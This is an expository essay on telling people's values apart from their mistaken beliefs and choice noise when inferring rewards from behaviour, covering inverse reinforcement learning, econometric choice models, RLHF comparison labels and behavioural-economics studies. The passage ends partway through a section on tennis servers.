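# Separating values, knowledge and noise in models of human decision-making

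## Three explanations of one choice

A person's choice depends on what she values, what she believes, and how well she turns the two into an action. Economists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers build models that try to infer people's values from their recorded choices, but beliefs and errors also shape those choices. An AI system that learns from someone's behaviour in order to help her should act on her values and correct for her mistakes and gaps in knowledge, so it needs some way to tell the three apart.

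A commuter can get to work by a slow bus or a fast train. Over ten working days, she takes the bus eight times and the train twice. She may like the bus more, perhaps because she always gets a seat and can read. She may prefer the train but not know that it runs on most mornings. If she thinks it runs only on Fridays, she would take it twice in those two weeks. Or she may prefer the train but choose carelessly, walking to the bus stop half asleep out of habit.

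Each explanation calls for different help. If she likes the bus, a helper should leave her alone. If she has the timetable wrong, someone should tell her once, and she will change her habits without further prompting. If she is careless, she already knows the timetable and could use a reminder as she leaves the house. Reminders would annoy her if she likes the bus. A helper who wrongly concludes that the misinformed commuter likes the bus will leave her on the slow route for years, and may even suggest other slow routes, expecting her to enjoy them.

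More detailed records would help a little, because the dates would show whether both train days were Fridays. But a commuter who likes a quiet bus, and finds it too crowded on Fridays, would take the train on the same dates.

### The decision in symbols

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters to the decision, such as being at home at eight o'clock in the rain. An *action* is one of the available options, here bus or train. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given only the current state and the action. The *reward function* represents what the person values by giving each state and action a number. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

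A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Based on her choices over the fortnight, the commuter's policy on a working morning is to take the bus with probability 0.8 and the train with probability 0.2. This fully describes her behaviour on those mornings but doesn't include her reasons for it.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields in its title, write the states as $S$, the actions as $A$, the reward as $r(s,a)$, the transition probabilities as $p(s'|s,a)$ and the discount factor as $\beta$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ then has the value

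$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \beta\,r(s_1,a_1) + \beta^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\big], \qquad s_0 = s,$$

the discounted sum of rewards that a person can expect if she starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The best policy makes this as large as possible. Writing $V(s')$ for the value of acting well from state $s'$ onwards, the worth of a single action is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

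For the commuter, $r$ covers the ride itself, and $Q$ adds what follows from it, such as getting to her desk early or late. Her choice depends on the $p$ she believes, which may differ from the true $p$.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error, solves this problem forwards, by finding a good policy for a given reward function. That works well when someone can write the reward down. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a list of rewards for a commuter's mornings, or for scrambling an egg, an example Rawat and Rust take from the robotics literature.

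### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem. Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which the abstract describes as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The MDP is unchanged except that the reward is unknown and the analyst infers it from data, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that can act successfully in some domain.

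Their starting point was a test for whether a given reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states, and label the actions so that $a_1$ is whatever the person does in each state. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the method, her policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

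Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities under action $a$, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of each state if she carries on as she does now. The condition requires that she could never gain by deviating once and then going back to her usual policy.

Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. One such function is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. To choose among these functions, they preferred rewards that are small and under which the observed actions beat the next-best actions by the widest margin. They could compute such a reward by linear programming. They also treated the more realistic case in which the analyst has only a sample of behaviour, not the whole policy.

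The assumption of optimality fits the commuter's choices poorly, though. If one option were better, an optimal chooser would pick it every day. Her eight-to-two split over the fortnight is optimal only if bus and train are exactly tied, which would mean she doesn't care which she takes. That seems a poor description of someone who takes one four times as often as the other.

The usual repair is the *softmax choice rule*, also called Boltzmann or noisy rationality. Better actions are more likely, exponentially so, but no action is ruled out:

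$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

The number $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, whatever its source. If two options are equally good, the person chooses each 50% of the time. If one is better by $\sigma$, the person chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is better by $3\sigma$, 95% of the time. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 100%.

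An analyst can run the rule backwards. Dividing the probability of the bus by that of the train cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

$$Q(s,\text{bus}) - Q(s,\text{train}) = \sigma \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39\,\sigma.$$

So the bus is worth 1.39 noise units more to her than the train, if the model is right.

This number has no natural unit, because nobody observes $\sigma$. Converting it into money takes another observation. For example, if the bus fare rose by £1 and she then split her mornings evenly, £1 would be worth 1.39 units to her. The number is also uncertain, because it rests on only ten days. If the days are independent, its standard error is about 0.79, and the 95% confidence interval just includes zero, which would mean she values the two options equally.

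The number is also a difference in $Q$, not in $r$. Suppose that arriving early is worth 2 units more to her than arriving late, that the train always gets her there early and the bus always late, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Arrival time then adds 1.8 units more to the train's $Q$ than to the bus's, so for the bus's $Q$ to be 1.39 higher, she must prefer the bus ride itself by 3.19 units. If she wrongly believes that both arrive at the same time, she prefers the bus ride by only 1.39 units.

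The bigger worry is that the model may be wrong. Under softmax, a person chooses the worse of two options at most half the time on average. Anyone who keeps taking the bus on eight days in ten is therefore inferred to prefer it, whatever her actual reason. Someone who chose by tossing a fair coin would take the bus on eight or more days in ten about 5% of the time, and under softmax someone who preferred the train would do so even less often. But if she habitually walks to the wrong stop, her error is systematic, and an analyst who inverts the model will mistake it for a preference. The same happens if she relies on a wrong timetable, unless the analyst has modelled her beliefs.

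Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeated suboptimal actions distort inferences about an agent's preferences. They use the term *planner* for the process, including its errors, that turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that behaviour alone does not determine which planner and reward function produced it.

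### Copying a person or inferring what she wants

The alternative to inferring rewards is imitation, also known as behavioural cloning, which trains a model on pairs of situations and actions to predict the action from the situation. Imitation doesn't assume that the person chooses well. It also can't attribute the wrong values to her, because it attributes none. It may be enough where the person is good at the task and the surroundings stay the same.

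An imitator would send the commuter to the bus on eight days in ten. If she has the timetable wrong, it will reproduce her mistake. If the city opens a tram line, it will have no behavior to copy, because she has never taken a tram. A reward function defined over features such as travel time, fare and crowding can score the tram before she has ridden it. Armstrong and Mindermann give three situations in which researchers prefer a reward function to a copied policy: when the system has to do better than the human, when it has to work in new environments, and when people need to interpret it. A reward function is also usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is.

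Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 example of transfer from Fu and colleagues. When Fu's team trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with an imitation method and then disabled two of its legs, it failed completely. When they instead recovered a reward function from the demonstrations and let the damaged ant learn from that, it developed a new crawling gait. The reward, unlike the old sequence of movements, still made sense for a body with two working legs.

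On a much larger scale, Barnes and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to 110 million trips in Google Maps, fitting a route preference function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16 to 24%, and they know of no larger published application. The drivers' situation is close to the commuter's and has the same ambiguity, since the trip data look the same whether a driver avoids a road because it feels unsafe or has never heard of it.

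Some methods sit in between. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used IRL to find a policy that is guaranteed to do about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm might never recover that reward. They assumed only that the expert is trying to optimise, "without necessarily succeeding". This guarantee works well for teaching a machine a skill. It is less useful to the commuter, because a policy that does about as well as she does could get her to work about as slowly.

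Reward inference can also do worse than copying. A system that treats the figure of 1.39 as her true preference, and then picks the best option for her, will put her on the bus on all ten days. This improves on her own choices if she likes the bus and took the train twice by mistake. But if she chose the bus because she had the timetable wrong, it leaves her worse off by removing her only two train rides.

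### The same formula in econometrics

Economists similarly distinguish *reduced-form* models, which summarise behaviour much as imitation does, from *structural* models, which try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind it. The argument for structural models is again that they can transfer to new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data hardly show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated other tax regimes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

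The tool for such work is *dynamic discrete choice*, and it arrived at the softmax rule independently of machine learning and well before it. McFadden (1973) had developed the rule for one-off choices, and Rust (1987), the same Rust who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended it to sequences of choices. In his version the commuter adds to each option's $Q$ a private term $\varepsilon$ that she sees and the analyst doesn't, and takes whichever total is higher. If these terms follow a particular bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel or extreme value distribution, and are independent across options and days, then the probability that the bus wins is exactly the softmax expression. The value of a state also takes a tidy form,

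$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\},$$

which feeds back into the $Q$ of the day before.

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) derived the same equations differently. They described behaviour by its running totals of certain features (for a commuter, these might be minutes travelled and fares paid) and looked for the most random policy that matches the observed totals. That policy is again softmax, with the same recursion for $V$ and with one weight per feature serving as the reward function. To fit the model, one guesses the weights, solves the MDP for the policy they imply, compares its feature totals with the person's, and adjusts the weights until the two agree. An economist who fits the same model by maximum likelihood gets the same weights. In an earlier study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for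 testing.

Rawat and Rust call the two frameworks nearly isomorphic, which is true of their formulas but not of their interpretations. In the econometric model, the commuter never makes a mistake, and on the two days she took the train she had a reason the analyst could not see.

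## Noise in human choices

The commuter took the train on two days in ten, and a softmax model treats those choices as random. There are at least four other possible explanations. She may have followed the crowd onto the platform by mistake when she meant to catch the bus. Her tastes may have changed for the day. She may have had a reason that nobody recorded, such as a heavy bag and a train that stops nearer her office. Or she may have given the choice little thought and taken whichever came first, because comparing the two wasn't worth the effort.

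An observer with more than a list of trips could often tell these causes apart. The traveler would regret a slip as soon as she noticed it. A heavy bag would lead her to take the train again the next time she carried one, so recording the bag would remove some of the apparent randomness. A change of taste might last several days, which would bunch the train rides together. Inattention should fade when more is at stake, for example on the morning of a job interview. The standard econometric model can't account for bunching because it assumes that the unexplained part of each choice is independent of the day before. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that economists make it to keep the computation manageable.

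### One formula, several explanations

In the econometric model, choices vary for reasons the analyst cannot see, such as a heavy bag or a passing taste, and the private term $\varepsilon$ covers all of them. Economists need a term like this to explain the variation because, as Rawat and Rust explain, the best policy in an MDP almost always picks a single action in each state.

IRL researchers more often attribute the randomness to the person. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced a Bayesian version of IRL and used softmax to describe errors in finding the best action. Maximum-entropy methods instead add to the person's reward a bonus equal to $\sigma$ times the *entropy* of her policy, a measure of how evenly she spreads her choices. Taken literally, this means she likes being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would. But the bonus equals what a person in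 the econometric model gains on average from her private terms, so the two models predict the same choices.

The two explanations of her choices have different implications for how to help her. With value measured in noise units and the train set at 0, the bus is worth 1.39. If the two train rides were mistakes, she gets 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 a day on average, and a helper who always sent her by bus would raise that by 0.28. If she took the train only when she had good reason to, her private reasons add 0.50 a day, bringing her average to 1.61, and the same helper would lower it by 0.22.

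Inattention leads to much the same formula. Matějka and McKay (2015) modelled a person who starts out unsure of her options and must spend effort on each unit of information about them. If she gathers the amount that is best for her, given that effort, her choices follow softmax, with a tilt towards the options she tends to choose anyway. More information would improve her choices, but not by enough to justify the extra effort.

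The explanations can make different predictions over a series of choices. Suppose tomorrow's bus and train are each worth 0 to her. In the econometric model, having both available is worth $\log 2 = 0.69$ noise units to her today, because something may come up that favours one of them. In Bayesian IRL, having both adds nothing, because the better of the two is still worth 0. An analyst who saw how much she would give up to keep both options open would, in principle, have evidence about which model fits her.

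### The scale problem

Because $\sigma$ is unobserved, the commuter's 1.39 is only a ratio of value to noise. Multiplying every reward and $\sigma$ by ten would leave every choice probability unchanged.

This causes trouble when an analyst compares people. Suppose the commuter's neighbour takes the bus on six days in ten. His log-odds, the logarithm of the share of days he takes the bus divided by the share he doesn't, are 0.41, and the commuter's are 1.39. If the analyst sets $\sigma$ to 1 for both, as is customary, the analyst will conclude that the commuter prefers the bus 3.4 times as strongly. But the neighbour may prefer it just as strongly and be 3.4 times as noisy. If a £1 rise in the bus fare brings both of them to an even split, their preferences are equally strong when measured in money and the neighbour is noisier, provided that the fare doesn't change how carefully they choose.

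Fixing the noise level $\sigma$ at 1 is harmless when one person makes one kind of choice, but if the noise varies between people, or between one person's easy and hard decisions, the analyst will mistake differences in noise for differences in value.

### Training AI systems on comparisons

AI developers use this convention on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers fit a reward function, called a reward model, to many such labels, then train the system to produce responses that score highly. The usual link between scores and labels is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_0$ for prompt $x$ as

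$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)]\}}.$$

This is the softmax rule for two options with the noise fixed at 1. If 73% of labels favour one response, the model scores it 1 unit higher than the other, and if the labels split evenly, both get the same score.

An even split can also arise when one response is much better but the difference is hard to see. Both may be fluent and confident, for instance, while one contains an error that takes ten minutes to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases with a model motivated by the inattention theory:

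$$\text{log-odds} = \text{attention} \times \text{value difference} + \text{default}.$$

The value difference is what the rater would report after considering everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier, zero or above, that can vary between pairs. The default covers anything that influences the choice regardless of value, such as a habit of picking the response on the left.

A 73/27 split gives log-odds of almost exactly 1. Many combinations produce it:

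| Attention | Value difference | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | anything | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The top row shows careful raters judging a modest difference in value, and the next shows hurried raters judging a huge difference. When attention is 0, raters ignore the content, and when the value difference is −1, most raters chose the worse response.

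Xing proves that this holds generally. For any response values and attention levels, setting each pair's default to its observed log-odds minus attention times value difference reproduces the data exactly. A larger reward model or a larger sample doesn't help, and a prior over rewards can only favour one explanation over another that fits just as well. If the analyst can rule out defaults, the majority choice in each pair shows which response is better, but not by how much.

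Low attention makes labels far less informative, even when attention is known and there is no default. By Xing's lower bound, distinguishing a value difference of 1 from one of −1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when attention is 0.1.

Uneven attention can also put a fitted ranking in the wrong order, as Xing shows with three responses whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose 88% of raters choose B over C, because that difference is easy to see, but only 60% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

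These shares don't fit a single scale, on which A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but they are only 0.4. An analyst can check real data for such mismatches, but the check won't catch every problem. If raters are consistently biased toward, say, familiar formats, the log-odds will still add up, and the reward model will learn to treat familiarity as quality.

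Xing recommends separating the causes by measuring the process of judging, especially how long each decision takes, as well as its result. The evidence comes from an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference on every trial. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer, as people took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Participants also varied sixfold in how strongly their answers depended on the true difference.

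That is a modest amount of information, and it comes from a task where the difference was easy to see. A rater who never notices a buried error has no reason to slow down, so her response time may look like that of someone who has compared the two responses properly. Xing also suggests giving raters help that draws their attention to the relevant difference, which seems more promising for buried errors because it changes what the labels contain.

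### When raters want different things

Raters can also disagree because they have different aims. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's inputs, including who the rater is and what she was asked to look for. They proved that a standard reward model fitted to such data ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. In the example of A, B and C, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B ranks first.

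A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's choices can fail to capture how much they care. Suppose that 60 of 100 commuters slightly prefer a route with stairs, while the other 40 use wheelchairs and can't take it. Even if everyone answers without error, the model scores the route with stairs 0.41 higher, the same result as for 100 identical people who slightly prefer it and choose carelessly. A system that maximises this score will recommend the stairs to everyone. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two cases, since people who disagree will repeat their answers, while careless people often won't.

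Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, with a wide range being a sign of conflicting aims. They tested this on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. The method detected the conflict, and using it made the chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a system's safety training.

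Different aims can produce the same mismatches as uneven attention. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so no single scale fits. Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, the data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes. The part of the log-odds that no single scale could represent made up 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling error alone. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

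So a single score doesn't quite describe what these voters want. The misfit is small, though, and the evidence for it weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes pool many people and many prompts, so the cycles could come from conflicting aims as easily as from uneven attention.

### When noise looks like a taste for risk

So far, noise has mostly blurred preferences. It can also create the appearance of one that nobody has.

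People tend to pay too much for a small chance of winning money and too little for a large chance. With losses they do the reverse, paying too much to avoid a small chance of losing and gambling when a loss is likely. Economists call this the *fourfold pattern*. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, the pattern arises because people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Losses also count for more than equal gains in the theory, which is called *loss aversion*. Many economists treat both the weighting and loss aversion as part of a person's attitude to risk, in which case a helper should respect them.

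In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the patterns appear even without risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, of which, say, 90 held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a *mirror*, she received the total divided by 100, so these boxes paid $22.50 for certain. Oprea measured how much she valued each set of boxes with a list of choices between the boxes and a sure payment, which rose by $1 per row, and noted where she switched. Valuing a mirror at anything other than its exact payout is a mistake that loses money, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

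Each of the 184 people in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, as prospect theory would predict if it described preferences about risk. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a risk preference is a mistake caused by complexity, meaning the effort of valuing something with many parts. When he ran the experiment on 113 students for five times the money, the fourfold pattern shrank in both versions. It was only 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong.

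In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argued that the experiment had confused people. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reported on his blog, Data Colada, that 21% of participants in Oprea's data valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those with no comprehension errors, 12.4% did so.

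Simonsohn also explained how careless answers could imitate prospect theory. Someone who picks a row at random from a list running from $0 to $25 will average $12.50, so she will overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. If some people are careless throughout, their errors will also correlate across lotteries and mirrors.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that errors fell sharply as participants received feedback. He also objected to the use of the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated. About three quarters of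 all departures went in that direction. In a separate reply to the blog post, Oprea denied that he had rejected prospect theory, saying that he takes it as a description of behaviour and asks what it describes.

The lopsided errors are inconclusive because random answers would be lopsided too. In Simonsohn's example, nine in ten random answers would fall on the side that prospect theory predicts. The careful participants' answers are evidence against the strongest version of Oprea's claim, since most of these participants priced the mirrors correctly and still showed the usual pattern for lotteries. But risk may also have made the lotteries harder to value, a possibility Oprea raises. Evidence from simpler designs, in which participants made single choices between two options, is conflicting. According to Oprea, Vieider (2023) found almost no difference between mirrors and lotteries, while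 Data Colada reports that Wu found large differences.

Both sides agree, however, that errors can look like a distorted view of probability. A system that advises someone on her savings could therefore mistake her difficulty with the questions for a dislike of risk, and then keep her out of investments she would choose if she understood them.

*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) measured how unsure people were that their decisions were the best ones for them. The less sure people were, the less their decisions responded to the stated probabilities and the closer their answers were to the middle of the range. This held for choices between lotteries, for updating beliefs on new evidence and for economic forecasts. It also held when the researchers made people unsure by making the problem more complex, which suggests that the uncertainty causes the distortion.

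Their explanation, as Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) summarise it, is that people who find a problem hard rely partly on a mental default. Someone who gives 80% weight to the stated probability and 20% to a default of 50:50 will treat a 90% chance as 82% and a 10% chance as 18%. This matches the overweighting of small chances in prospect theory, but the person has no special feeling about small chances and would treat them differently if the problem were easier.

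Measures like this could also help with the scale problem. If a person reports how unsure she is about each choice, the analyst can measure the noise without inferring it from the choices. This measure is only as accurate as her sense of her own uncertainty, and a rater who has missed a subtle error may feel quite sure.

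## Choices made on false or missing information

A commuter who has the timetable wrong makes the same mistake every morning. Unlike noise, her mistake doesn't average out over a longer record, so an analyst who ignores her beliefs only becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion about her values as the data accumulate.

Her information can fall short in several ways. *Ignorance* means that she doesn't know a possibility exists, as when the city has opened a tram line she has never heard of. A *false belief* is a probability far from the truth, as when she is sure that the train runs only on Fridays but it runs every day. *Uncertainty* means that she spreads her probability over several possibilities, which need not be a mistake. If the train runs on only three mornings in ten and she gives it a 30% chance, her belief is accurate even though she doesn't know whether the train will run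 today.

Someone who is uncertain will check a departure board if the answer could change her choice. Someone with a confident false belief sees no reason to check, and someone who has never heard of the tram doesn't know there is anything to look up. A difference in values remains even when people know the facts. If the commuter knows that the train runs, isn't being careless and still takes the bus, she prefers the bus. Telling her the truth is therefore a natural test, although it only works if she believes it.

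### Two commuters with the same bus share

Suppose that the bus is worth 4 noise units to the commuter, and that the train is worth $u$ if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. She gives it probability $p$ of running, so on average she expects $pu$ from going to the station. If she takes the bus on 80% of mornings, the softmax rule gives

$$4 - pu = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad\text{so}\qquad pu \approx 2.61.$$

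Every pair of $p$ and $u$ with this product fits her behaviour equally well. She may be fairly sure the train will run but not like it much ($p = 0.9$, $u = 2.9$), or she may like it very much but doubt it will run ($p = 0.3$, $u = 8.7$). Data from a thousand more mornings at the same 80% rate would not favour either explanation.

Suppose she is now told that the train always runs. If she doesn't like the train much, she compares a value of 2.9 for the train with 4 for the bus and still takes the bus on 75% of mornings. If she had only doubted that the train would run, she compares 8.7 with 4 and takes the bus on about 1% of mornings. The train and the bus would be worth the same to her if her earlier belief that the train would run was $p \approx 0.65$, so a helper only needs to know whether that belief was below 65%.

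If the train runs on only 30% of mornings, the doubting commuter's belief is correct, but a live departure board would still help her. Leaving noise aside, she could take the train when it runs and the bus when it doesn't, which would raise her average from 4 to 5.4. The board would not help the commuter who values the train at 2.9, because she prefers the bus even when the train is running. Whether a commuter looks at the board is therefore evidence about her values as well as her beliefs.

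A change in the train fare could also separate the two explanations, if she pays only when the train runs. A rise that costs her 1 unit lowers the train's expected value to her by $p$. She would then take the bus on 91% of mornings if $p$ is 0.9 and on 84% if $p$ is 0.3. Detecting that difference would take more than a hundred mornings. Researchers have mostly used stronger evidence, from people who are better informed or whose goals the researchers already know.

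### Comparing experts with ordinary shoppers

If the station staff who live on the commuter's street mostly take the train, she might do the same with their knowledge. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) applied this reasoning to headache pills. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for its own brand, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. A shopper who pays the extra $4.30 may value something about Bayer, or she may wrongly think it works better.

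In their model, the shopper believes that the national brand is worth $\Delta v$ dollars more to her than the store brand, while the true difference is $\Delta\tilde v$. She buys the national brand if $\Delta v$ is at least as large as the price difference $\Delta p$. If she buys it and $\Delta\tilde v$ is smaller than $\Delta p$, she loses $\Delta p - \Delta\tilde v$. For example, a shopper who thinks Bayer is worth $5 more to her, when it is really worth $1 more, loses $3.30 on each packet if the price difference is $4.30. The researchers needed experts because a shopper's purchases are evidence about $\Delta v$ but not about $\Delta\tilde v$.

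The study combined purchase records for 125,114 American households from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of many of these households about their occupations and knowledge. In one survey, people had to identify the active ingredients of five brands of painkiller. The average respondent got 59% right and pharmacists got 89%.

Pharmacists bought national brands of headache remedy 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. The researchers then controlled for income and other demographics and compared people shopping at the same chain, in the same area and quarter. Pharmacists and physicians still chose store brands about 15 percentage points more often than other shoppers. Shoppers who identified every active ingredient chose store brands 19 points more often than those who identified none. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and considered store brands just as safe, occupation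 made little difference, as one would expect if pharmacists choose differently because of what they know.

Bronnenberg and colleagues inferred mistakes from these differences by assuming that informed and uninformed shoppers get the same true benefit from a brand, including any comfort from a familiar box. This is a *normative assumption*, which defines what counts as a value or an error and cannot be supplied by observation alone. On this assumption, the 15-point gap implies that more than half of people's purchases of national-brand headache remedies are mistakes. Without it, the gap might simply mean that pharmacists care less about brands.

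The researchers had some evidence against that alternative. Health workers were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt or sugar, so they don't seem to be thriftier in general. Chefs, however, bought more store-brand headache remedies as well as more store-brand pantry staples. The researchers suggested that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over to other products, but chefs may also be less attached to brands.

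Expertise mattered much less for most food than for health products. Being a pharmacist or physician lowered the chance of buying the national brand by about a quarter on average across 50 kinds of health product, while being a chef lowered it by 2% across 241 kinds of food and drink. By the study's logic, people who pay more for branded food are mostly getting something they value, unless chefs are mistaken in the same way.

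The comparison also doesn't show which piece of knowledge would change a shopper's mind. A pharmacist knows what is in the pills, which facts matter and how to use them. Cox, Coney and Ruppe (1983), cited by Bronnenberg and colleagues, told shoppers that two products had similar active ingredients and found no discernible effect on what they bought. If a shopper's choices didn't change after such a message, an assistant might conclude that she values the brand, when she may not have understood why the message mattered.

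Painkillers pose a further difficulty because believing in a pill can make it work better. If a shopper's faith in Bayer gives her more relief, correcting her belief takes away part of the benefit. The model leaves this out by assuming that information doesn't affect how much a product helps.

### When the goal is winning

Professional tennis offers another way to separate beliefs from values, because a server presumably wants to win. If an analyst can take that goal as given, they can infer from a server's choices what he believes about his chances.

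Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where servers aim: to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Serves that always go to the same place become easy to return, so good servers vary their aim. In a game-theoretic equilibrium, every direction must give the server the same chance of winning the service game, since otherwise he would gain by using a better one more often. The researchers estimated these chances from point-by-point match records and found them unequal for most of the elite server-receiver pairs they tested.

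They then worked backwards from the end of the service game to find the best direction at each score. By their estimates, this strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. Small advantages add up under tennis scoring, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of service games. The estimates assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, but in a real match he eventually would.

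Anderson and colleagues investigated why servers miss these gains by fitting models in which each server tries to win but may misjudge the chances. The models included softmax noise, but the fits attributed very little of the servers' behavior to it. A server with little noise would split his serves between directions only if he thought them about equally good, so the fitted beliefs rated the directions nearly equal, contrary to the match records. When the model assumed that servers plan the whole game, the fitted beliefs were also too pessimistic. Andy Murray won 72% of his service games against Djokovic, but his fitted beliefs implied that he would win only 58%.

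Models in which servers look no further than the current serve or point fit best for seven of the ten elite pairings. But looking beyond the current point would add little to a server's chances of winning if his beliefs were accurate. The researchers concluded that most of the loss comes from wrong beliefs, not from an inability to plan.

Nobody asked the servers what they believed. Their beliefs are inferred from whatever the goal, the planning horizon and the noise in the models leave unexplained, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the models' treatment of those three. Researchers also disagree about whether servers are making a mistake at all. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to equilibrium, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues attribute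 their different result mainly to analysing the service game as a whole, whereas earlier studies treated each serve as a separate game.

The assumption about the goal is open to question too. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same collection of match records to study how much risk servers take. A harder serve wins more points outright but misses more often. Klaassen and Magnus (2009) had found that servers don't strike this balance quite right, and treated the difference as inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumed that players choose perfectly but may enjoy winning a rally more than winning with a single shot. If a point won outright counts as 1 and a point won in a rally counts as $\beta$, the server maximises

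$$P(\text{win the point}) + (\beta - 1)\,P(\text{win it in a rally}).$$

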